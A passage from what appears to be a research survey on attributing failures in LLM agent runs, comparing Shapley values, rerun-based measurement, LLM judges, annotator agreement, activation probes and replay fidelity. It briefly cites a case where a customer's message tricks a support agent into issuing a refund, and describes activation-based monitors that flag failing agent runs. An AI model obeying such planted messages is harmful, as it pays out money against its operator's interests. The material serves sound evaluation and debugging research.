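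Holding a later action fixed while earlier ones change can also create situations that would never arise. In the refund run, if the analyst fixes the payment at step 7 and lets the agent redo everything before it, the agent could find the current policy, compute the right amount and still have to pay the wrong one. In orders that fix step 7 first, doing so raises the probability of failure from 0.20 to 1, so the step gets 0.80, although its value drop is only 0.10. Shapley values can therefore assign a lot of responsibility to a step that only carries out an earlier decision.

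*SkillShapley* (2026) reports a related problem for the steps of written instructions that agents follow. When each step depends on the one before it, removing any step may make the whole task fail, so a large Shapley value may show only that the step was structurally necessary. The calculation also requires many reruns. A run of 50 steps has about $10^{15}$ possible sets of fixed steps, so an experimenter has to randomly sample orders in which to fix the steps. With ten reruns per set, one order takes about 500 reruns, and a stable estimate needs many orders.

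### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that reruns agents to estimate both single-step effects and Shapley values. To test one step, the tool keeps everything before that step, lets the agent choose the action again, and continues to the end several times. Shah calls this *resampling* the step. No one has to supply a correct action, because the comparison is with what the same agent would normally do.

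Resampling a step also redraws every later step. The agent continues from the history before the chosen step, so resampling step $k$ gives a success rate of $V(h_{k-1})$. In the refund run, this rate is 0.80 for steps 1 and 2, 0.75 for steps 3 and 4, 0.25 for step 5, 0.20 for step 6, 0.10 for step 7 and 0 for step 8. Reading the ticket at step 1 is harmless, but resampling it ties for the largest effect because the agent gets another chance to avoid the later mistakes.

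Shah handles this with a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. For later steps, the reruns give no clear evidence that choosing again would help.

The step the rule selects depends on the number of reruns. A 95% bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, excludes zero once there are about four successes. With 10 reruns per step, steps 5, 6 and 7 of the refund run seldom produce four successes, so the rule selects step 4 about two thirds of the time. With 20 reruns, it selects step 6 more often than any other. With 100 reruns, it selects step 7 about 99% of the time. More reruns make smaller chances of rescue detectable, so the selected step moves later even though the run has not changed.

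With enough reruns, the rule finds the last step at which the agent had any chance of success, which is the point of no return with a threshold of zero. This conflicts with Shah's example, in which a customer's message tricks a support agent into giving a refund. Shah says that blaming the step that issues the refund is a category error, because the agent made the decision one step earlier. But if the agent would change its mind 5% of the time before issuing the refund, a large enough experiment would select the refund step. A minimum effect size would help, though someone would have to choose it. The experimenter could also subtract the success rates of neighbouring steps, which gives the value drops.

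Shah planted a joint failure in an artificial three-step model. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and the reported totals imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The tool estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The single-step effects would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, although the true total is 0.91.

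This shows that the calculation works on a three-step model with a known answer. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the results do not establish how well the method divides responsibility in a long agent run with real tools.

### The smallest set of corrections

A developer may care more about which steps to correct than about percentages. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to recover the expected outcome, with later steps free to adapt. If correcting one step is enough, that step is the ordinary decisive error. If the agent would use the wrong account and the wrong amount every time, the set contains both steps, and a test that corrects only one step at a time would find neither.

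As with the decisive error, correcting the final answer on a question-answering task is always enough to make the task succeed. Rafi and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by looking for the step that introduced the error.

FALAT builds an expectation of how the task should go, traces which steps depend on which, and narrows the candidates to at most three. A language model then judges whether correcting each candidate would be enough, without rerunning the agent, so the method doesn't really search for sets of steps. With the same underlying model, FALAT named the labelled step in 46.0% of the automatically built Who&When runs, compared with 37.3% for CHIEF, an earlier method. On the hand-built runs, FALAT named it in 25.9% and CHIEF in 17.0%. Since every run in that benchmark has one labelled step, these results don't test the part of the definition that allows several steps. Rafi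 and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be imprecise when errors at several steps interact.

Readers' judgments can also be spread over several steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 failed runs. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. A developer can use the ranking to see which problems are least controversial, but a mark from two of three experts does not mean that a step has two thirds of the causal responsibility.

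### Root causes in accident investigation

Safety researchers have a more basic objection to looking for the step where a failure began. Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents in well-defended systems happen only when several failures combine, none of which would be enough alone. He concluded that attributing such an accident to a root cause is fundamentally wrong. He also warned that people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

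Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to describing accidents as chains of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that a chain's starting point is largely arbitrary, and that investigators often stop when they reach a person they can blame. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal. An investigator could start the chain with a worker who washed out some pipes without a device to stop water getting past. But several of the plant's protective systems were switched off or inadequate, so the plant would have been dangerous even without that mistake. Leveson instead looks for the controls that should have kept the system safe and asks why they failed.

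Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, argues that investigators construct causes as much as they find them, because their model of how accidents happen determines what they look for. In his account, accidents can arise when ordinary variations in people's work, none of which has to be a mistake, combine in an unusual way.

In the refund run, the company kept an outdated policy among its current files, left the required check to the agent's discretion and allowed irreversible payments without approval. None of these is a step, so none can get a responsibility share. The shares divide only the agent's starting 0.80 chance of success. The other 0.20 was missing before the agent did anything, and some of that may be the company's fault. Deleting the old policy could raise the starting chance for every future customer.

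The analogy has limits. Cook was writing about systems with many layers of protection, such as hospitals and power plants, where one mistake is seldom enough to cause a disaster. Many agents have few protections or none, so a single command can delete the only copy of a file. Developers can also test claims about what caused a failure by rerunning an agent hundreds of times from the same point, which accident investigators can't do with a chemical plant.

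Defenders of a single label can reply that, in practice, a repair has to go somewhere. *DCFA* (2026) describes the decisive error as the most actionable point for repairing a task failure. This is reasonable if a developer can change only one thing in one run. But the best place for a repair need not be where the failure began, or even in the run. Requiring human approval for large refunds would have stopped this payment whatever had gone wrong earlier.

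Trainers have less freedom, because they can reward or penalise only the agent's own actions. They could still divide a penalty among several steps in proportion to each step's value drop. In the refund run, the correct arithmetic at step 5 would then get the same penalty as opening the outdated policy at step 2.

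## Whether labelled steps mark where the run was lost

Shen and colleagues found that when coding agents fail, the single step that a person or a judge labelled after reading the record is usually not one where the chance of success dropped. This matters to a trainer who wants to penalise steps in proportion to their value drops. Finding those drops takes hundreds of reruns for each failed run. Thousands of failed runs already have labels, which could have replaced the reruns if they had usually fallen on the drops.

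### Restarting 47 failed runs

Shen and colleagues gave 150 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the runs. They studied failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because it solved the others nearly every time or almost never, which made them of no use for the study.

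To restart a run from the middle, the experimenters repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and compared every response with the original. They dropped the run if a response differed, usually because a command had printed something random. About three quarters of the runs matched throughout, which left 47 failed runs with a median length of 75 steps.

The experimenters then had the agent continue eight times from every fifth step, or every tenth step after step 50, and used the benchmark's own tests to check whether each rerun succeeded. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, they tried points in between to narrow down the location of the drop, then added more reruns on both sides of the largest drop. This took about 331 reruns for each failed run, 15,576 in total. They call the step with the largest drop the *decisive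 step*, which, unlike a decisive error, need not contain a mistake.

Four judges from OpenAI read the same runs, mixed with ten successful ones, without being told how any had ended. They used the prompt from Traverse, which asks for the earliest error or a statement that there is none. Claude Opus 5.5 and one person with a software background labelled 40 of the runs under the same rubric. For each step a main judge named, the agent continued at least 16 times from just before it and 16 times from just after.

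### Where the labels fell

The four judges named a step 162 times on the failed runs and answered "no mistake" 26 times. At 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the agent succeeded at least as often after the labelled step as before it. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step or a step in the short interval to which the search had narrowed it, and all seven were in three runs. Another 43 labels came after the certified point of no return, when the agent had almost no chance of success left.

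| Who labelled | Failed runs called correct | Successful runs flagged | Tested labels with no drop | Labels on the decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 1 |
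| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 |

The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each flagged eight of the ten successful runs. The human and Claude almost never flagged a successful run, but their labels on failed runs were not clearly better placed. Recognising a successful run therefore seems to be a different skill from finding the step where a run was lost.

In one failed run, the agent had to fix the spacing between subfigures in a plotting library. By the end of step 5 it had read the right part of the code, and it succeeded in 9 of 32 reruns from that point. At step 6 it decided that a different class must handle the spacing and ran a harmless search for it. It succeeded in none of the 32 reruns from after that step. Three judges named step 17, where the agent first set out this wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 named step 49, a test run that passed.

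The decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of the 47 runs, and it was usually a step in which the agent only read something. The judges put 31% of their labels on edits, although only 6% of the decisive steps were edits. An edit makes a wrong idea visible in the code, so a reader can easily see the mistake there.

Often, no single step marked where the run was lost. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion, and in the median run the largest drop made up 39% of the total loss.

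The judges also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of the 57 runs. The two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52, so the four main judges count as roughly three separate opinions. When o3 judged the same 20 runs three times, its answer stayed the same on only five of them.

### How much of this is noise

The count of 7 in 188 understates how well the judges did, because the reruns do not locate the decisive step very well either. When Shen and colleagues simulated their search on curves fitted to the 47 runs, it found the exact step in only 28% of simulations and came within three steps in 47%. A judge who always named the true largest drop would therefore match the measured one only about 28% of the time. The judges' 4% is still far below that, and it is close to chance, since 162 steps picked at random from the same runs would land on the measured step or interval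 about four times.

The 66% figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on locating the largest drop, but it is also noisy. If a step lowered the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, 16 reruns on each side of it would show no drop about a third of the time. For a fall from 0.5 to 0.2, that would happen only about 5% of the time. So some of the 107 labels may mark small losses, but few can mark large ones. The 162 labels fell on 95 distinct steps, and only four of those steps had a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

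Shen and colleagues also gave labels credit for being close, by calculating how much of each run's total loss lay within one step of the label. The average was 16% for the two GPT-6 judges, 9% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for o3, compared with 4% for a random step and 7% for the agent's first edit. The newest judges' labels therefore contain some information about where a run was lost, but not enough to replace the reruns.

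Agreement with other judges is a poor substitute for measuring the share of the loss that a judge finds. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, agreed most with the labels of judges from other model generations but ranked only fourth by share of the loss found. A benchmark that treats one model's labels as the truth would favour judges that read runs in a similar way.

### Restarting at a label

A controller needs to know at which step to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step at which starting afresh with the remaining steps is worth at least 0.10 more than continuing. They calculate that restarting failed runs at this point raises expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labelled lowers it by 0.03 to 0.08.

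This comparison favours the restart point. The experimenters had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a controller using the curves would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, but the judges lost credit for every successful run they flagged. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the two GPT-6 judges' labels led to success 32% of the time, slightly more than the 29% for the restart point, which gave no restart in 17 of the 47 runs. Nearly all the harm from those two judges came from false alarms on runs that were going well. GPT-5.5 and o3 also placed their labels too late to leave many steps for a new attempt.

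Real restarts give firmer evidence that the restart point is useful. For each of the 30 runs with a restart point, the agent made eight fresh attempts with the remaining budget. It succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

In 13 of these runs, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting and continuing are the same thing there, so any difference between them is noise, and the success rates were almost identical (26% and 27%). In the other 17 runs, restarting succeeded 49% of the time, against about 25% for continuing. Part of this gap may arise because the rule selects points with unusually low estimates, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it. Nobody ran the same check at the steps the judges labelled.

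### A second agent from the same family

Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its runs. They measured 60 failed runs with another 20,720 reruns. They found no drop in the success rate at 63% of the labelled steps they tested, and 14 of 240 answers matched the decisive step. Forty of the failures were erosion and 20 were cliffs. This time the two GPT-6 judges flagged all ten successful runs.

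The repetition makes it less likely that the main result was a fluke, but both agents come from the same model family, use the same agent software and work on the same benchmark. The 47 runs come from just 21 tasks, so they are not all independent. Failures on tasks that an agent nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, could look different.

Some late drops may also have occurred only because the agent was running out of steps. The main agent used up its remaining steps in 31% of its reruns. The weaker agent did so in 58%, well above the 35% that the experimenters had set as acceptable. For the main agent, the step limit does not explain the mismatch with the labels, because 60 of 98 labels (61%) still showed no drop when the 18 runs that had originally reached the limit were excluded.

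### Why the last step is so often right

A labelling rule alone can also place the label far from the step where the run was lost. Naagarajan and Streif scored a trivial method that always names the last step without reading anything. On three sets of failures by Llama agents in simulated airline and retail service, this method matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every real method they tested on those sets, including GPT-4o as a judge.

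If a change to the database makes the correct result unreachable, the label goes to that change. Otherwise, by convention, it goes to the step where the agent gave up, meaning where it handed the customer to a human or last used a tool. That step is nearly always at or close to the end of the run.

Most of the failures were of the second kind. So were 530 of the 596 failures mentioned earlier, which come from a separate collection, leaving only 66 (11.1%) with a ruinous change that replay confirmed. For the 530, a step number records where the agent stopped working, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measured cause. Naagarajan and Streif also looked at 38 failures that did have a confirmed step. There, the best rule based on position alone was right 44% of the time, and a random guess 43%. (These runs were very short, which is why guessing did so well.)

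The share of failures with a confirmed ruinous step varies widely by task, agent and test, so the 11.1% is not a general rate for agents. It pools airline failures, where the share was 36.4%, with retail failures, where it was 2.3%. In telecom tasks, 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures contained such a step, while none of a Mistral agent's 30 airline failures did. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when the test was whether the repository could still be repaired, and 52.4% when it was whether the reference patch could still be applied.

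The other 89% of failures may still have had a step where the agent lost most of its chance of success. Replay detects only dead ends, and an agent can ruin its chances without changing the database, as the refund agent did at step 4.

Position matters less on other benchmarks, but still needs checking. In the automatically built part of Who&When, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more than the best method in the original paper (25.4%). Later systems reach up to 51.6%, so they must be using the runs' content. Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report how far a method beats the best fixed-position guess, which seems a sensible minimum for any benchmark with one label per run.

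### How far annotators agree

Annotators can agree on a step that isn't where the run was lost, but if they can't agree on a step, most of their labels must be wrong. The figures from several benchmarks that appear to answer this question measure quite different things.

| Source | Benchmark | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | Alpha of 0.64 | The responsible step |
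| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | Alpha of 0.72 | The responsible agent |
| Rahman and colleagues | Traverse | Kappa of 0.73 | The location of the first mistake |
| Barke and colleagues | AgentRx | Mean kappa of 0.89 | Apparently the type of failure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 15% to 30% of labels uncertain | Each annotator's own confidence |
| In and colleagues | MP-Bench | 16.2% of marked steps marked by all three | Any step that contributed |

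The highest figure, 0.89, is not good evidence that annotators agreed on the step. Barke and colleagues mention it in their introduction alongside both the step and the cause of the failure. But when they describe the calculation, they say that three people applied the same list of failure types to 30 runs, and they conclude that the list is well defined. Two annotators can agree that an agent misread a tool's output while pointing to different steps.

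For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues divided the runs among three experts, so in the first round no run had a second label for comparison. The experts then discussed the labels they were unsure of until they agreed, and each reviewed another expert's labels to check that they were applying the same standards.

Chen and colleagues report agreement for both the step and the agent, and the step was harder to agree on. But they also write that they distributed the runs evenly among three annotators in that round. An agreement coefficient needs at least two labels for the same run, and it isn't clear how many runs had them.

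Annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on a single final label, so the published data omits the disagreements. The discussion doesn't establish whether the chosen step affected the outcome.

### Keeping several labels

In and colleagues argue that benchmarks should keep the disagreement between annotators. Three experts annotated their benchmark, MP-Bench. They could mark several steps in each run, and for each one they gave the reason and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. Annotating the 289 runs took about 346 hours.

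These percentages exaggerate the disagreement about what mattered most. If three experts all mark the same crucial step, and each adds four lesser ones that nobody else marks, they agree on only one of the 13 steps marked, or 8%, even though they agree completely about the crucial one. The experts behind the 16.2% figure never had to choose a single step, so that figure can't be compared with agreement on a first mistake or a decisive error.

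In and colleagues also claim that language models only seemed bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. They asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared that ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. On runs of a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On automatically built systems, whose runs are much shorter, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different developers improved the results.

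The models found many of the steps that experts marked. But it is easier to score well when several answers are accepted than when only one is, so the improvement does not by itself show that earlier tests underestimated the models. It also does not show whether the marked steps caused the runs to fail, since nobody reran the agents from those steps.

There is still a good case for labelling several steps, and gradual failures strengthen it. If a run loses its chance of success over many steps, a benchmark with one label will mark a judge wrong for naming another step that mattered just as much. The written reasons are also useful because a developer who disagrees with an expert's idea of a good strategy can ignore the labels that depend on it.

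### What was done wrong

The label and the measurement in the rerun experiments can both be right, because annotators were looking for a mistake, not a fall in $V$. In the plotting run, the chance of success collapsed during a harmless search, but a careful reader has good reason to object to the wrong diagnosis at step 17 instead.

Small drops also support the reply. In the refund run, opening the outdated policy at step 2 broke the agent's instructions but lowered $V$ only from 0.80 to 0.75. With 16 reruns from before the step and 16 from after it, an experimenter would see no drop about 45% of the time. A mistake that the agent makes every time produces no drop at all, even though it is the kind of mistake a developer should fix.

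Judges may also score badly because they haven't been told which step the label is meant to mark. Naagarajan and Streif explained the give-up convention to a Mistral model that had been looking for an early root cause in the airline failures. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another, and it did not get worse on any run.

The reply works less well for the labels that Shen and colleagues tested, because the Traverse prompt counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available and also contributed directly to a wrong outcome or prevented a correct solution. So a judge that flags a step in a successful run is mistaken, even if the step was careless. A missing drop is weaker evidence against a label on a failed run, since the agent might have made the same mistake in most of the reruns too.

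Different questions also can't explain why judges given the same prompt name different steps, or why one judge changes its answer when it rereads the same run. Labels can serve as a record of how the agent acted only if annotators agree on how it acted. In the customer-service runs that Qi and colleagues studied, human annotators agreed only moderately, even though they cited specific evidence for every mistake.

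A labelled step may be useful for repair even if $V$ did not fall there, because a correction can supply information that the agent would not have found by itself. In the ReplayRCA experiments, Canale and Soulis asked models for repairs and tested each repair by running it. A label from a reader who only looked for a mistake needs the same test before a developer can rely on it for a repair.

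## Whether the agent must be rerun to find the step

Testing a repair by running it requires a copy of the agent's environment and a way to restore that environment to its state partway through a run. Many developers have neither, but they do have the record of the run, and a language model can read it for a few cents to look for the step where the failure began. The answer's usefulness depends on how the model reads the record and what the record contains.

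### Three ways to read a record

In their 2025 paper introducing the Who&When benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways for a judge to find the mistaken step from the record. The judge could read the whole record at once and name a step. It could read one step at a time and stop at the first one it labeled a mistake. It could also use binary search, repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining record contained the mistake until one step was left.

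Given the task's correct answer, GPT-4o as the judge found the labelled step in 25.5% of the automatically built runs and 7.0% of the hand-built ones when reading step by step, and in 12.5% and 5.3% when reading the whole record. Random guessing would have found it in 19.1% and 4.2%. On the longest hand-built runs (93 steps or more), all three procedures scored close to zero. Reading the whole record was much better at identifying the responsible agent (about 55%, compared with 35% for reading step by step). It also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per hand-built run, compared with 88,000 for reading step by step.

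Those scores are now mostly of historical interest. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted newer models on part of the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra identified the labelled step in 52.4% of the automatically built runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the hand-built ones. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

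The advantage of reading step by step did not appear on TraceElephant either, where Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best with the whole record (28.1%, compared with 16.7% step by step and 12.9% with binary search). One weakness of reading step by step is that the judge stops before it can see whether the agent repairs the mistake.

Even a weak judge can be useful over many runs. In the hand-built system, all three procedures identified the agent most often responsible for failures, although they were usually wrong about the step in any one run. Identifying that agent may be enough for a developer deciding which one to work on first.

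### LongRCA Bench

Longer records are still difficult. Zhang and colleagues ran five existing methods on all 1,140 failed runs in LongRCA Bench, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The best method, which summarises the record at several levels and takes a vote among several analyses, identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs. With the same judge, the five methods scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap.

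The paper's own method scored 24.1%. It divides the record into segments, summarises each one, and uses the summaries to choose candidate steps. It then reads the original text of those steps, because a summary can leave out the detail that matters. If one agent was carrying out another's instruction, the method also retrieves that instruction and checks whether the error was already there, in which case it attributes the failure to the instruction.

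One travel-planning run shows why a judge has to trace an error back to its source. An agent searching for lodging recorded prices per night as if they were totals for two nights, and later agents built a budget on those figures. A check corrected a mistake in the food budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Someone reading backwards from the final plan would pass several steps that repeat the wrong price before reaching step 73, where it first appeared.

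A judge that agreed with the final labels as often as the student annotators agreed with one another would score only about 40%, so a score of 24.1% is less poor than it sounds. Stronger judges help a little. On a 200-run subset, the new method scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

### What the record leaves out

Some records contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues compared these with complete records, which also include the instructions and messages each agent received and the system's configuration. The accuracy of a GPT-4o judge that could look up individual steps rose from about 17% with the partial records to 30.3% with the complete ones.

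Without the inputs, a reader often cannot tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the responsible step from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When failures. Logging the inputs is therefore an easy improvement for any developer who controls the system.

Adding limited reruns raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the step was correctly identified in about seven more of the 220 runs. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps and described what the agent should have produced at each. The system replayed the run to that point, added guidance to the agent's input and checked the next three steps. It never continued to the end of the task, so it tested whether the guidance removed the local error, not whether the agent would then complete the task.

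The scoring also limits how much reruns can improve the judge's score, because the labels came from people reading the records. If a rerun correctly showed that a labelled step had made no difference, and the judge changed its answer, the new answer would be marked wrong. The three-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how well reruns identify causes.

### Checking a run against constraints

AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of constraint violations. A language model first writes constraints that apply to every run, based on the tool schemas and any written policy. At each step, it then writes more constraints based on the task and what has happened so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and an assertion to check.

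In one retail run, for example, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counts the available options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's claim. Code can check this constraint, but vaguer ones need a language model. AgentRx logs every violation with its evidence, and a judge reads the run together with the log, which it can overrule.

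With GPT-5 as the judge, the violations raised step accuracy in the retail runs from 29.9% to 42.7%. On Magentic-One, which had no written policy, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 35.6%, even with a checklist of failure types added. Accuracy on the cloud-incident runs was already 80.2% without any help, but half of those runs had three steps or fewer.

Accuracy also depends on how the tool writes the constraints. On 45 runs from earlier benchmarks, violations of constraints written step by step raised accuracy from 51.9% to 61.5%, while violations of constraints written all at once from the full record lowered it to 47.4%. A judge working alone cost about $0.05 per run, and the version that writes all the constraints at once cost $0.18.

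A real violation may not be where the failure began. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to step 51, where a safety filter did block a request, but the run had gone wrong well before that.

### What a judge's activations contain

All these methods rely on what a judge writes. The judge's *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, might contain information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues tested this in seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families.

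Each model read the Who&When records, and the experimenters saved its activations at the last token of every step. They did this at two points in each of the model's layers. At each point they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives every step a score

$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the standardised vector of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The training data marked the labelled step in each run as 1 and every other step as 0. On a new run, the step with the highest score was the probe's answer.

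The experimenters also tried to get this information into the model's written answer, with a method they call *grafting*. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text influences the current position. The experimenters used the training runs to pick one group of heads that tended to attend to the labelled step, and another group that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On a new run, they chose a step by a vote among the first group and pushed the second group towards writing that step's number. The method needed labels to choose the heads, but not for the new run.

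The table gives the range of step accuracy across models. For prompting, it uses the best of three prompts for each small model.

| Method | Automatically built runs | Hand-built runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the small models | 11.1% to 23.8% | 3.6% to 17.9% |
| Probes on the small models | 36.5% to 47.6% | 17.9% to 28.6% |
| Grafting in the small models | 22.2% to 38.1% | 10.7% to 28.6% |
| Prompting five frontier models | 42.9% to 52.4% | 25.0% to 39.3% |

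Both methods beat prompting for every small model on both sets of runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it. This claim is stronger than the comparison supports, because the probes were trained on labelled runs and the prompted models were not. The probes may have learned where labels usually fall or what a labelled step looks like. Position alone probably doesn't explain the result, since always naming the same step does much worse on the automatically built runs. A classifier trained on the text of each step would have been a fairer comparison.

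Grafting is somewhat better evidence, since it works through the model's own attention. Internal signals beat prompting the same small model, but asking the best frontier model for the step worked better than every probe and graft. A developer who can use a frontier model would therefore do better to ask it. The probes also learned to reproduce readers' labels, including any mistakes the readers made about the cause.

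### Detecting a failure without locating it

Naagarajan and Streif looked at the activations of the agent itself. Their monitor needs no labelled failures, only some runs known to have succeeded. For each activation, it calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the steps of those runs. It then measures how unusual the agent's activations $h_t$ are just before step $t$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

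where $d$ is the number of activations. The score for a run is the largest $z_t$ of any step.

On 660 airline and retail runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.787. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Counting the steps gave 0.716, comparing the text with that of successful runs gave 0.551, and asking a Mistral model whether the run had failed gave 0.433. Some of the monitor's success came from the length of the runs, and after correction for length its AUROC was 0.679.

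Even a good ranking can produce many false alarms when failures are rare. If the monitor flags 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alerts are real when 5% of all runs fail, and only 6% are real when 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

The monitor is much worse at naming a step than at detecting a failure. On three sets of failures, the step with the largest $z_t$ matched the label in 12%, 31% and 53% of runs, well below the accuracy of always naming the last step. Any one unusual step is enough to detect a failure, but the most unusual step might come when the agent tries to recover, long after the mistake. Most labels in these sets mark where the agent gave up, though, so the low scores do not prove that the unusual steps were unimportant. Reruns from those steps could test whether they mattered.

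### What a rerun has to reproduce

An experimenter can learn about the original run from a rerun only if the rerun starts from the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for checking this. Under *exact replay*, the same actions and random draws produce an identical continuation. Under *equal outcome distributions*, individual continuations may differ, but over many attempts they succeed, or fail in a given way, as often as continuations from the original state would.

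Reruns only need to follow the same distribution as the original run to estimate $V(h_t)$, because it is an average over possible continuations. Exact replay is necessary to claim what would have happened in this particular run with the same random outcomes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well saved snapshots meet the stricter standard in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They saved 24 states from the middle of runs, restored each one five times and checked the copies with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the saved data. The hashes were identical, and the five copies also behaved identically in all 24 cases. But the copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

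The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decides when a tool fails. Every restored copy therefore started the stream from the beginning, although the original run had already used part of it. When the experimenters also restored the position, every divergence from the original run disappeared. Comparing the copies with one another would never have revealed the problem, because they all agreed. Comparing them with the original run revealed it, and rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning would have too.

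The task's final result did not change in any of these cases, because the program kept retrying until its tools worked. A language model might change its plan when a tool fails, but this experiment did not test that.

To replay a run exactly, the experimenter should restore the random stream's position, but estimating $V$ requires fresh random draws for every rerun. If 24 reruns all start from the same position, they will tend to meet the same tool failures, and the estimate will reflect one set of random draws instead of 24.

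### Replaying failed runs in AppWorld

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of a GPT-4o agent working in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, payment and music apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and the verdict of the task's tests. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched.

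Most of the extra mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match with the documented settings, the first difference was in text about when a login token would expire. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code, and 24 of these 25 runs ended with the right database changes and verdict, while the other ran out of time. Ignoring printed output shrank the gap between the two settings from 26 runs to four. But a live agent would have read that text and might have acted differently because of it.

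Strict matching can also leave an unrepresentative set of runs. With the documented settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with 20 or more interactions matched, while every run with at most one login matched. Discarding mismatched runs may therefore remove most of the long ones, where finding the step by reading is hardest. Shen and colleagues discarded about a quarter of their runs because they did not match, so they could also have lost most of their long runs.

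Two restored runs can pass every check and still continue differently. Liu and Lu took one run that matched the original under both settings and added the same short program to the end of each version. The program logged out and then tried to use the first login token again. With the documented settings the token still worked, but after the resets the app rejected it. Resetting the generator had made every login produce the same token, so logging out had cancelled the first one too. An agent continuing from those two states could have met different errors for reasons unrelated to its mistake. This was a single run in an old version of AppWorld, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

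### Cost and hosted models

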